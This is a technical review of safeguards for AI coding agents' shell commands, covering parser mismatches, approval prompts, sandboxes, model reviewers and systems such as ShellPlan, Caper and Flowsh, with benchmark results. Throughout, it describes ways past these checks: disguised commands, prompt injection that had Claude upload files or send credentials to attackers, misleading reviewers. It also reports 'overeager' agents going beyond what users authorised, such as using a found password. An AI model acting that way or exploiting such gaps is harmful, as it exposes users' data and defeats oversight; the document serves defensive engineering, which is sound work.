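Passing such a test gives limited assurance. If 3,000 randomly generated strings produce no fault, the true fault rate for strings generated the same way is probably below 0.1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. But an attacker doesn't choose strings at random and needs only one that works. With a short grammar, developers can test every combination of constructions up to a certain length, which is another reason to keep *R* small.

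A security fix can break ordinary work. Joshi describes a change that hid files containing passwords. It passed a security review but stopped the agent from reading settings files that some projects needed. Joshi's remedy is to run a fixed set of ordinary tasks after each security change and compare the checker's decisions with the previous ones. For a command checker, this would show new needless prompts before users had to answer them.

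### Does prompting leave the hardest commands to a person?

A checker that prompts whenever it can't parse a command asks users to review the commands that are hardest to parse. Users are busy, often tired of prompts, and unlikely to interpret shell grammar more accurately than the parser. An attacker could write a command that the checker can't parse so that it reaches a person who will approve it.

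This objection is a good reason not to rely on prompts, but it isn't a reason to approve commands automatically instead. If a person refuses a dangerous command with probability *c*, prompting stops a share *c* of such commands, while automatic approval stops none. Even the 5% refusal rate late in Anthropic's experiment is better than zero. Prompting compares less well with automatic refusal, which stops every dangerous command and has the sole drawback of also blocking some harmless ones.

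Developers can reduce that burden by returning an unreadable command to the agent with the reason and a request for a simpler version. The agent can often replace a complicated string with two or three plain commands. If it is following an attacker's instructions, it may rewrite a harmful command too, but the checker can then read the new version and apply the rules to it.

Li gives some evidence that returning commands to the agent works with frontier models, but less well with small ones that run on a user's own machine. In one test, models used ShellPlan, which accepts only part of bash's syntax, and some tasks were designed to elicit syntax outside that part. Six frontier models completed 20 of 24 such tasks and all 36 standard development tasks. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 tasks of both kinds. Together, the ten models completed 74 of 100 tasks under ShellPlan, compared with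 93 without a gate.

A user can do something similar by hand in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, when a user rejects a command with a comment, the model receives the comment and continues working. The user could write "split this into separate commands", which is easier than working out what the original command would do.

A model can also examine the string before the user sees it. *Sema Code* (2026) describes an embeddable coding agent that does this to stop users from blindly approving disguised commands. If the model flags a command as a possible injection, the agent either adds a severe warning to the prompt or refuses the command. This is safer than CARE's use of a model, because here the model can only make the outcome stricter. However, users may start to assume that a prompt without a warning is safe.

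### What the prompt should show

A person can judge a command well only if the approval prompt describes it accurately. Joshi points out that the model writes this description, so a dangerous command can appear with a reassuring explanation. Joshi's rule is that the prompt should first show why the software requires approval, then anything the model has written.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much the source of a request's description affects whether it is approved. They asked 15 language models to approve or refuse an agent's requests to send emails, make payments and take other actions. In one version, the models saw only the agent's description. In the other, they saw a card that trusted software had built from the actual request. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. In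 one attack, the agent added a hidden recipient to an email and didn't mention it. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals came from a test artefact. The emails contained placeholder text instead of real reports, which was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

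The experiment had no human participants, and people may pay less attention to a detailed card than a language model does. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent's description whenever it is visible. The card helped that approver only when it left out the description. The language models decided almost the same way with or without it. Until somebody tests this with people, the cautious choice is to hide the agent's description until the user asks for it, and to label it as unverified.

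The card also displays invisible characters as codes, shortens a long run of blanks to a count, and marks any value that doesn't fit on the screen, to keep an agent from hiding the harmful part of a command. It flags any interpreter that receives a program as an argument. Two different requests must never produce the same card. Joshi adds that a user should have to scroll to the end of a long command before approving it, and that a phone shouldn't offer one-tap approval for a command the software has flagged.

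A prompt for a loop that the checker doesn't read might look like this:

```
Approval needed: the checker can't read loops.

Command:    for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done
Folder:     /home/ana/report
Hidden characters: none

Agent's explanation (unverified): [show]
```

If the parser understands a compound command, the prompt can also mark the part that no rule covers, so that the user doesn't have to recheck the others. But it should do this only when the string is in *R*. If the parser has missed a command, the user is even less likely to notice from a list of parsed commands than from the raw string.

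The results of Kodathala and colleagues don't automatically transfer to agents that send strings to a shell. In their system, a shell command is a list of separate arguments, so the trusted software doesn't have to work out where one argument ends and the next begins. If an agent sends bash a string instead, a card built from the parser's output can be wrong if the parser misreads that string.

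## Can the agent run exactly what the checker read?

A parse mismatch can lead to an unauthorised approval only because the agent runs the original string. If it ran the parser's result instead, a command that the parser missed would never start. This design is called *single-interpretation execution*. The software reads the string once, checks the result and starts the programs from that result:

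1. plan = compile(*s*)
2. decision = rules(plan)
3. If the decision is allow, run the plan.

No shell receives *s*, so *C*(*s*), the set of commands that can run, comes from the same parse as *P*(*s*), the set that the rules covered. The condition *C*(*s*) ⊆ *P*(*s*) therefore holds by construction, and developers don't have to show that two parsers agree.

### Tools that take an argument list

In the simplest version, the agent's tool accepts a program and a list of arguments instead of a string. The operating system can start a program from such a list without a shell:

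```
["git", "commit", "-m", "fix login; add test"]
```

The semicolon is an ordinary character here, and the checker doesn't have to parse anything to find the command.

Programming languages have long offered both methods. *Child process*, from the documentation for the JavaScript runtime Node.js, describes `exec`, which passes a string to a shell, and `execFile`, which starts a program directly from a list. *Uncontrolled command line*, from the security scanner CodeQL, recommends the list where possible. Claude Code offers both methods for hooks, which are commands that users set to run at certain points in a session. If the user fills in the `args` field, Claude Code starts the hook's program without a shell, but the agent's own Bash tool still takes a string.

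OpenAI's *Local shell* describes an earlier tool of this kind. The model's command arrives already split into arguments, and the sample code runs it without adding a shell. OpenAI now marks that tool as outdated. Its replacement, described in *Shell*, offers "a complete terminal environment", and the sample request joins three commands with `&&`. In Microsoft's documentation for the newer tool, the model's call contains `ls -l` as one string.

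A tool that takes an argument list instead of a shell string loses the shell's own features. The Node.js documentation mentions redirection and wildcards, but pipes, variables and `&&` are lost too. To run the earlier example, `NODE_ENV=test npm test 2>&1 | tail -n 20`, a list-based tool would need a separate field for the variable, which OpenAI's older tool had. Without a pipe, the model would receive the whole test output instead of the last 20 lines, unless the tool also had a setting for that. Agents often join several commands in one string, so an agent limited to one program per call would have to make many more calls.

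Passing a command as a list doesn't always keep the shell out. The list can name `bash` as the program and contain a whole script as one argument, which is the form Codex typically receives. The checker therefore has to stop shells and other interpreters. On Windows, running a batch file can start a system shell even when the caller supplied a list, as zooba reported to Python's developers.

Jing's gate can accept a more structured request, with a named operation, full file paths and typed arguments. An approval produces a credential that works once and only for that exact request, including its arguments and the identity of the files. If anything changes between approval and execution, the credential doesn't match. But even with typed requests, Jing found that two parts of the system assigned different roles to one field, so the same request got opposite decisions depending on how it arrived.

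### How ShellPlan builds and checks a plan

ShellPlan, Li's replacement checker, lets agents keep writing shell strings. It compiles a limited part of bash's language into a plan with this structure, where braces mean "any number of these":

```
plan    = command
          or plan ";" plan
          or plan "&&" plan
          or plan "||" plan
          or plan "|" plan
command = { assignment } program { word } { redirection }
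```

A word can contain plain text, variables, wildcards and command substitutions. Each command substitution is a nested plan. The program's name has to be plain text, so ShellPlan prompts for approval of `$tool ls`. It also prompts for approval of any string that doesn't fit the structure, such as one with a loop.

Before anything runs, ShellPlan checks every command in the plan, including those inside substitutions:

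- The rules permit the program, and it isn't an interpreter or another program that ShellPlan always asks about.
- If the program has a specification, the options and operands fit it.
- Any variable assignments before the program affect only language, time zone or display settings.
- Redirections stay within the policy. Under read-only rules, output can go only to `/dev/null`, which discards it.
- If `git` is part of a pipeline, no other part writes to a file or runs a program without a specification. Such a program could change git's configuration while git was starting.

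If any command fails, ShellPlan asks about the whole string and starts none of it.

ShellPlan does the shell's work itself when it runs an approved plan. It expands each command's words just before that command starts, then checks the expanded argument list again. It also confirms that the program is outside the project. Before starting `git`, it compares the repository's settings with a list of harmless ones. It then starts the program with `execve`, the Unix system call that takes a program and an argument list. A plan can stop partway through if a later command fails its second check.

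Suppose the rules allow `grep` and `head`, and an agent wants the first 20 matches from the folder of notes used earlier:

```
grep -n "fix; later" notes/*.txt | head -n 20
```

| Step | What ShellPlan does |
|---|---|
| Compile | Finds two commands joined by a pipe. The semicolon is plain text, and `notes/*.txt` contains a wildcard. |
| Check | Confirms that the rules permit both programs and the specifications accept their options. |
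| Expand | Replaces the wildcard with `notes/april.txt` and `notes/may.txt`. |
| Check again | Compares the final arguments of each command with its specification. |
| Start | Finds both programs outside the project, connects them with a pipe and starts them. |

If the string ended with `> hits.log`, the first check would fail under read-only rules, and neither program would start.

### What the two theorems guarantee

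Li's first theorem covers what ShellPlan starts. If a string doesn't compile or fails the first check, ShellPlan starts none of its commands and opens none of its redirection targets. If the string passes, ShellPlan directly starts only the plan's commands that also passed the second check and a few fixed probes, such as the one that reads git's settings. No part of the string goes to a shell.

This theorem doesn't require ShellPlan to parse strings as bash does. If ShellPlan misreads a string, it runs the commands it parsed, which have already been checked against the rules. A command that it overlooked can't run, so a parsing error may give the agent the wrong output but can't cause an unauthorised approval.

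The second theorem applies to plans in which every program has a specification, and it proves limits on their effects. Such a plan can write only to permitted redirection targets, apart from temporary files that `sort` creates and the index file that `git` refreshes. The only processes that run are the checked commands, ShellPlan's probes and any helpers named in trusted settings.

It rests on two assumptions:

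- **The surroundings are trustworthy.** An attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files inside the project. Programs and settings outside the project are sound, and so are the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits.
- **Programs behave as specified.** Each one reads its options the way its specification describes, and writes no files beyond the exceptions above.

The first assumption could fail if the user had already approved an installation that placed a harmful program outside the project. To check the second, Li tested the options, as described earlier, and ran nine `git` subcommands with each of the 85 repository settings on ShellPlan's list. None of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. But these tests covered particular versions in one Linux container, so developers would have to repeat them for other systems.

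The second theorem excludes `npm test`. Neither theorem restricts what a permitted program reads, so `cat` could still show the agent a private file outside the project.

### Results against attacks

ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 active strings in Li's six test sets under read-only rules. A checker that refused everything would also approve none, so this result means little without the results on harmless commands. ShellPlan did well on those too, as described earlier.

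Li then gave ten models a set of tasks, nine of which involved an attack, and compared four arrangements. The rules allowed 15 inspection programs, and nobody was available to approve anything else. When ShellPlan stopped a command, the agent therefore had to rewrite it or use a separate tool for reading files.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 90 runs) | Benign tasks completed (of 100 runs) | Median delay per task |
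|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A second language model as reviewer | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

No attack succeeded against ShellPlan in 90 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate extends up to 4.1%. In a larger test with disguised attacks, ShellPlan stopped the attack in all 250 runs, compared with 146 successful attacks without a defence. These results cover only Li's attacks, and someone who studied ShellPlan's code might find a more effective one.

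The theorems describe ShellPlan's design, and the code that implements it can still contain mistakes. Li's own audits found eight security faults in an early version, six more in the next, and one more in the version that produced these results. The last fault appears only when the user allows writing. If folders are linked in an unusual way, ShellPlan could then fail to recognise git's own files and let a command change them.

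ShellPlan's delay is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. The reviewing model was about 4,700 times slower than ShellPlan but completed 13 more benign tasks.

Most of the lost tasks deliberately called for syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support. Such tasks made up 40 of the 100 benign runs, probably a larger share than in ordinary work. On the 60 standard development runs, the agents completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without a defence, a gap small enough to be chance. The frontier models completed all 36 of theirs either way, so the whole gap came from the four smaller models, which completed 13 of 24 with ShellPlan and 17 without.

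ShellPlan held up a command in 54 benign runs. The agents still finished 36 of those runs, 27 by rewriting the command. On the tasks with unsupported syntax, the smaller models completed only 5 of 16, compared with all 16 when their commands weren't held up.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex and switched off Codex's own shell. Five attacks that had worked under Codex's normal checker no longer worked. ShellPlan also blocked four commands that change project files, which Codex normally permits when the user allows writing there, so Codex was less able to do ordinary development work.

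### Costs on real work

The replayed agent sessions give a better idea of how ShellPlan would fit into existing products. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan approved 343 of 456 read-only steps (75%), compared with 73% for Codex's checker. In the 12 sessions from OpenHands, another coding agent, every command began with `cd`, and ShellPlan approved none of the 108 read-only steps.

Across both sets, ShellPlan approved 61% of the read-only steps. It held up most of the others because of `cd` or `nl`. If Li added support for both, and nothing else in those steps caused a problem, the share approved would rise to about 96%. The OpenHands agent's tool could also have a separate field for the working directory, as OpenAI's older tool did, so the model wouldn't need `cd`.

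Commands that change files are harder to approve. With writing enabled, ShellPlan approved only two to four of 20 test commands that changed ordinary project files, depending on the rules. An agent with a separate editing tool can do without most such commands, but it would still have to ask for approval before running many code formatters or build steps.

ShellPlan also has to reproduce bash's behaviour closely enough for agents to rely on the output. On SWE-bench Verified, all 343 comparisons matched bash byte for byte. Li also tried 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection of Linux commands with English descriptions. ShellPlan approved 434 of them under read-only rules, and 407 of those gave exactly the same output. Most of the other 27 involved changing system data, long output or a deliberate stop, but one exposed a fault. A smaller command shows the same fault:

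```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan prints `test=` because it doesn't pass the pipe's contents to the command inside the substitution. Both programs are permitted and nothing harmful runs, but an agent that got an empty result from a similar command might conclude that a file was empty and make a bad decision later. The other known difference is minor. If the current directory's path begins with two slashes, `pwd` prints only one under ShellPlan.

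Running the plan directly doesn't stop files from changing between the check and their use. Li tested this by repeatedly replacing a folder with a link to a place outside the project while ShellPlan was writing to that folder. ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the project in 1,000 rounds, but 741 rounds ended in an error that its code didn't handle. These failures are safe, but a finished product would need to report them properly.

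### Is a restricted shell practical?

Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes a restricted shell that AI systems already use in production for a narrower job, inspecting servers that Datadog's customers run. Rshell supports pipes, wildcards, loops, command substitution and `cd`, but starts no programs from the server. Instead, Datadog's developers wrote their own versions of about 40 commands and left out features such as saving the output of `sort` to a file. According to Datadog's *rshell* (2026), the shell allows no commands or file access until a developer grants them.

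Because Datadog's developers wrote rshell's commands themselves, they don't have to assume that the server's programs match a specification. But they have to maintain every command, and some differ from the originals. For example, rshell's version of `jq`, a program for processing structured data, supports only part of the usual language. Rshell suits an agent diagnosing a slow server, but not a coding agent, which needs compilers, test runners and package managers that would be impractical to rewrite.

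Crush, a coding agent, still runs the computer's own programs. Its source file *run.go* parses each command string once and runs the result inside Crush with the mvdan.cc/sh interpreter. If the string doesn't parse, Crush returns an error. Just before a program starts, Crush checks the program's final argument list against a list of blocked commands. Crush supports far more of the shell's language than ShellPlan does, although the interpreter lacks some of bash's features, according to its documentation.

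A check that runs only as each command starts may stop the last of four commands after the first three have already run. Checking the whole plan beforehand, as ShellPlan does, prevents most of these partial runs. The developer also has to check redirections, because mvdan.cc/sh uses a separate function for files that the shell itself opens. Even if the interpreter parses the string accurately, a list of blocked commands is still easy to get wrong.

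| Design | Pipes and wildcards | `cd` | Programs installed on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-list tool | No | Through a separate field | Yes |
| ShellPlan | Yes | No | Yes |
| rshell | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crush's interpreter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Crush and rshell show that single-interpretation execution is practical and that supporting `cd` is ordinary engineering work. Deciding what each program may do is harder, and it is just as hard with a normal shell. The most realistic use for a coding agent is to run read-only commands from a checked plan and ask the user about everything else.

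If the user approves a string that doesn't compile, the agent can send it to bash, because the approval covers the string itself. The agent must not do this automatically, because a product that fell back to bash whenever compilation failed would run the strings its checker couldn't read.

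## What limits the harm when the check is wrong?

If the operating system blocks changes outside the project folder, a command the parser missed can't delete photographs the user keeps elsewhere. Other protections use a second model to judge the command, or check the command's changes before making them permanent. None of these relies on an accurate list of the commands in a string, but each relies on something else being right, such as the operating system's restrictions or the second model's judgement.

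### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox limits a running command and every program the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's own machine can by default write only to the current project and temporary folders and have no network access. The operating system applies these limits when a program tries to change a file or open a connection.

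Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, introduced a similar sandbox for Claude Code and explained why it must limit both network and file access. A command could read the user's private keys and send them away if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if files were unprotected. Claude Code's network traffic goes through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections to approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

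In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%, because a command confined to the project can run without approval even if the checker can't parse it. The figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, and Anthropic's developers may run different commands from other users.

The project itself remains exposed, because an agent needs to be able to change it to be useful. Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, which protects the saved history, but a command can still delete work that the user hasn't committed. This also stops `git commit` from working inside the sandbox, because committing writes to that folder. A sandboxed command can also do harm later, for example by changing a build script that the user then runs in an ordinary terminal.

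Data can also leak through an approved domain. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. A list of domains can't distinguish requests by their credentials, so Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own.

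### Does approval remove the sandbox?

VS Code has both a checker and a sandbox, and approving a command doesn't expand its access. Running a command outside the sandbox requires a separate approval, "Allow Outside Sandbox". If a command needs one more folder, VS Code may let the user grant access to that folder and then rerun the command inside the sandbox.

According to OpenAI, an allow rule in Codex lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Codex already runs routine commands inside the sandbox without asking, so users need allow rules mainly for commands that the sandbox would stop. In OpenAI's own settings, one rule allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which fetch proposed code changes from GitHub, and another allows commands that inspect the company's servers (OpenAI, 2026). All of these commands need the network.

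The invented shell shows what harm a parsing error can do under each design. The user has allowed `look`. The checker reads `look plan % erase map` as a single `look` command, but the shell also runs `erase map`.

| What happens | Sandbox stays on, as in VS Code | Allow rule removes the sandbox, as in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| `map` is in the project | The command deletes it | The command deletes it |
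| `map` is elsewhere on the computer | The sandbox stops the deletion | The command deletes it |
| The missed command sends a file to an unapproved server | The sandbox stops it | The file leaves the computer |
| The checker fails to recognise an allowed command | A prompt, or the command runs in the sandbox | The command runs in the sandbox and may fail there |

The middle rows favour VS Code, provided the user has turned its sandbox on. The last row favours Codex, because a needless "no match" often does no harm when the command works in the sandbox anyway. A Codex user without allow rules also can't lose the sandbox through a misread rule match. But when a misreading does produce a match, the command the parser missed runs with all the access of the user's account. Li's tests showed that an allow rule can also take a harmful command out of a working sandbox when the parse is right.

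Broad allow rules weaken the sandbox's protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allow every command beginning with `python`. For these users, the sandbox no longer restricts Python programs started that way, even if the parser makes no mistakes.

Keeping the sandbox on and widening it slightly is safer than removing it for a whole command. A Codex user could turn on network access for a short list of domains instead of writing an allow rule for `gh`. Every sandboxed command could then reach those domains, which is a drawback, but a command the check missed still couldn't change files outside the project.

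### Models as reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode has a second model judge actions that the rules and built-in lists haven't already allowed. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. It flags suspicious actions in a quick first pass, then reasons at length only about those. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the full process blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.5% for the first pass alone.

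The reviewer also allowed 17% of 52 real *overeager* actions, where Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic collected these from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% is therefore a miss rate among known dangerous actions, not the share of approved actions that are harmful or of attacks that succeed. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, and the set can't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

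In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake that a better shell parser wouldn't correct. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history on the server.

Anthropic later reported better results on other tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers refused only 13.6% of them. Those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, though, so they were probably easier to judge than overeager actions. In another test, with attacks designed by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer.

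None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the first result is mostly evidence about the models rather than auto mode's reviewer.

Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, considers only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven, and only three of those refusals ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it and advise against treating it as a guarantee.

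A command that matches a Codex allow rule needs no approval, so it doesn't go to the reviewer. If a parsing error causes the match, the missed command gets past both the sandbox and the reviewer. Claude Code has a similar gap for commands that match its narrower allow rules. A developer could close the gap by sending every command that leaves the sandbox to the reviewer, though this would require more model calls.

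A reviewer also can't rely on the user's wishes if the user has passed on an attacker's instructions. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

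### Caper: run the command, then decide

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example that no parser could solve. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes:

```
make clean && make
```

The same request and command can delete different files in different projects, because the program `make` follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. In one project, the Makefile's "clean" instruction deletes `build/`, which the second command recreates. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which contain the source code and its history.

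Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Save a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. Run the command there with the network off, record its requests to the operating system, and hold back its output.
3. Reduce the record to a short report of file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of files that hold passwords or keys.
4. Give a reviewing model the report, the command and the conversation with the user.
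5. If the reviewer approves, keep the changes and send the output to the agent. Otherwise, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

For the harmful Makefile, the report would list the deleted source files, and restoring the snapshot would bring them back. Caper keeps the same execution that the reviewer judges and doesn't run an approved command again, so the string can't be interpreted differently on a second run.

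The full record is too long for a model to review efficiently. In one benchmark, the median size was 62.5 KB for the full record and 0.9 KB for the report. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines, so the reviewer can tell whether a program edited a file or replaced its contents with a stub.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 shell tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request carelessly can leak data, delete files or weaken security. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, contains 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each of these tasks has a *safe twin* with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows results for Caper, three of the six other systems, and the same agent without any approval step.

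| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Across all six systems, harm rates ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and from 35.3% to 94.1% on YoloFS-Ext. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues designed, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is good evidence that someone other than the agent that proposed the command should make the decision.

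Some of the differences between systems may come from the software around them, since YoloFS and auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the others didn't. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by putting Caper into Claude Code in place of auto mode's reviewer, with the same agent and reviewing model. Harm fell by about a third on SABER, to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, where the harm is hidden inside a tool, it still fell by almost nine tenths, to 6.9%.

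Another test on YoloFS-Ext shows how much the report contributes. The reviewing model was the same throughout:

| What the reviewer received besides the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but a reviewer given predictions still blocked most of the harmless counterparts. Running the command mainly helped the reviewer approve safe commands with confidence. The reviewing model also matters. With a weaker one, the report of the command's effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

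The 1.0% figure is one blocked twin out of 102, and the twins do simple things such as copying a few files. A real build may change hundreds of files and be harder to judge. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approval, partly because it declined or paused more often with Caper. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring rules before the comparison, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the other systems.

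Caper adds about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, plus about three seconds for the reviewer. That is reasonable for a build but slow for listing files. A developer could skip Caper for commands that a strict parser recognises as read-only, although a parsing error could then let other commands skip it too.

Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or undo a change on another computer. Caper therefore turns the network off and reports attempted connections. If `npm test` tried to empty a shared database on another machine, Caper would block the connection and report the attempt to the reviewer. But tests that legitimately need the database would fail too. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing some services, such as the sites that distribute software packages, because whatever they send back stays in the container. However, the attack on Cowork shows that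 a request to an approved service can itself carry data out.

The decision is also based on a single execution. A program could behave well when it detects Caper's container and do harm later, or an attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

### Flowsh: track where the data came from

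Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, use *information-flow control*, which labels data and restricts where it may go. Their shell, Flowsh, labels each file and server as trusted or untrusted and records who may read its data. As a command runs, Flowsh combines the labels of everything the command might have used:

command's label = agent's label ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted

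The symbol ⊔ combines labels and keeps every restriction, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Cal may read another, only Ben may read data drawn from both. The agent's label covers what it read earlier in the conversation, and Flowsh stores the labels with the files, so they last into later sessions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a private design document with published research, and one of the papers contains hidden instructions to install a program and run it on the document. The agent can download and search the papers without approval. But once it reads the untrusted paper, the agent's own label becomes untrusted, and installing the program would change protected files, so Flowsh asks the user first. If the program later tried to send the private document to the program author's server, Flowsh would stop that request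 too.

Flowsh keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then checks them against the policy. If any change breaks the policy, the user accepts or rejects all of them together, because applying only some could leave the project inconsistent. Network requests can't wait until the command finishes, so a proxy checks each one before sending it. If the proxy blocks a destination, the agent can ask the user to approve it and then retry the request.

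Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and programming tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For the attacks, they assumed that once a malicious text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. The results therefore don't depend on the model resisting the attack. With nobody available to approve anything, they were:

| Protection | Office and programming tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
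|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Read-only sandbox with little network access | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The three attacks that got past the standard sandbox all wrote a settings file that can make VS Code run a program later. Flowsh stopped every attack and still let the agent do most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the standard sandbox allowed. It did worse on the office and programming tasks, particularly those that mixed untrusted and private data. The agent completed only 6 of 27 runs of that kind, compared with 21 when someone could approve exceptions.

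With an ideal approver, Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed office or programming task. The sandbox that allows everything needed 6.7, because Kim and colleagues counted a prompt for every action whose safety a system couldn't guarantee. The comparison is therefore with asking about nearly everything, not with a typical product. Nobody has yet tested whether real users make better decisions with Flowsh's prompts.

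The policy in these tests guards against outside influence more than against ordinary mistakes. It lets an agent that has read only trusted data send private information to any server. It also lets an agent delete most files in the project, whatever the agent has read. A stricter policy could block those transfers of private information, but it would cause more approval prompts.

The labels also have to be right. In the tests, software package sites had a trusted label, so a harmful package the user had asked for would also count as trusted. Someone also has to decide which files are private and who may read them. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, but none let users label data by trust. They attribute this to both the effort involved and the difficulty of the concept.

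### What each protection still trusts

The table shows how the four protections apply to a command that the parser missed and no person reviewed. The comparison is based on a sandbox that limits network access to approved servers, and on the versions of Caper and Flowsh that their designers tested.

| Protection | What has to be right | The command deletes a project folder | The command sends a private file to an unknown server |
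|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Its limits and the operating system | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Model reviewer | The model's judgement of the command's text | May block it | May block it |
| Caper | The container, the snapshot and a model's judgement of the effects | Can undo it | Blocks it |
| Flowsh | The labels, the policy and the software that tracks data | Allows it | Blocks it if the agent or command has used untrusted data |

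Of the four protections, only the model reviewer can fail in both cases simply by misjudging a command. It is also the easiest to add to an existing agent, because it needs no container or labels. A sandbox is a better first protection, since its limits still hold when the model is wrong. Caper adds the most inside the project, where the sandbox is weakest. Unlike ShellPlan, which runs only the commands it has checked, none of the four corrects the misreading itself.

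Harm to other computers is harder to limit because the agent sometimes needs to act on them. To publish code, for example, it must be able to contact GitHub from the sandbox, and restoring a snapshot can't undo what other people have already downloaded. Developers can still limit what the agent's credentials permit. In Claude Code's web version, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them to a request only after checking details such as whether the agent is pushing to the permitted branch. A `git push` that the parser missed could then change only that branch.
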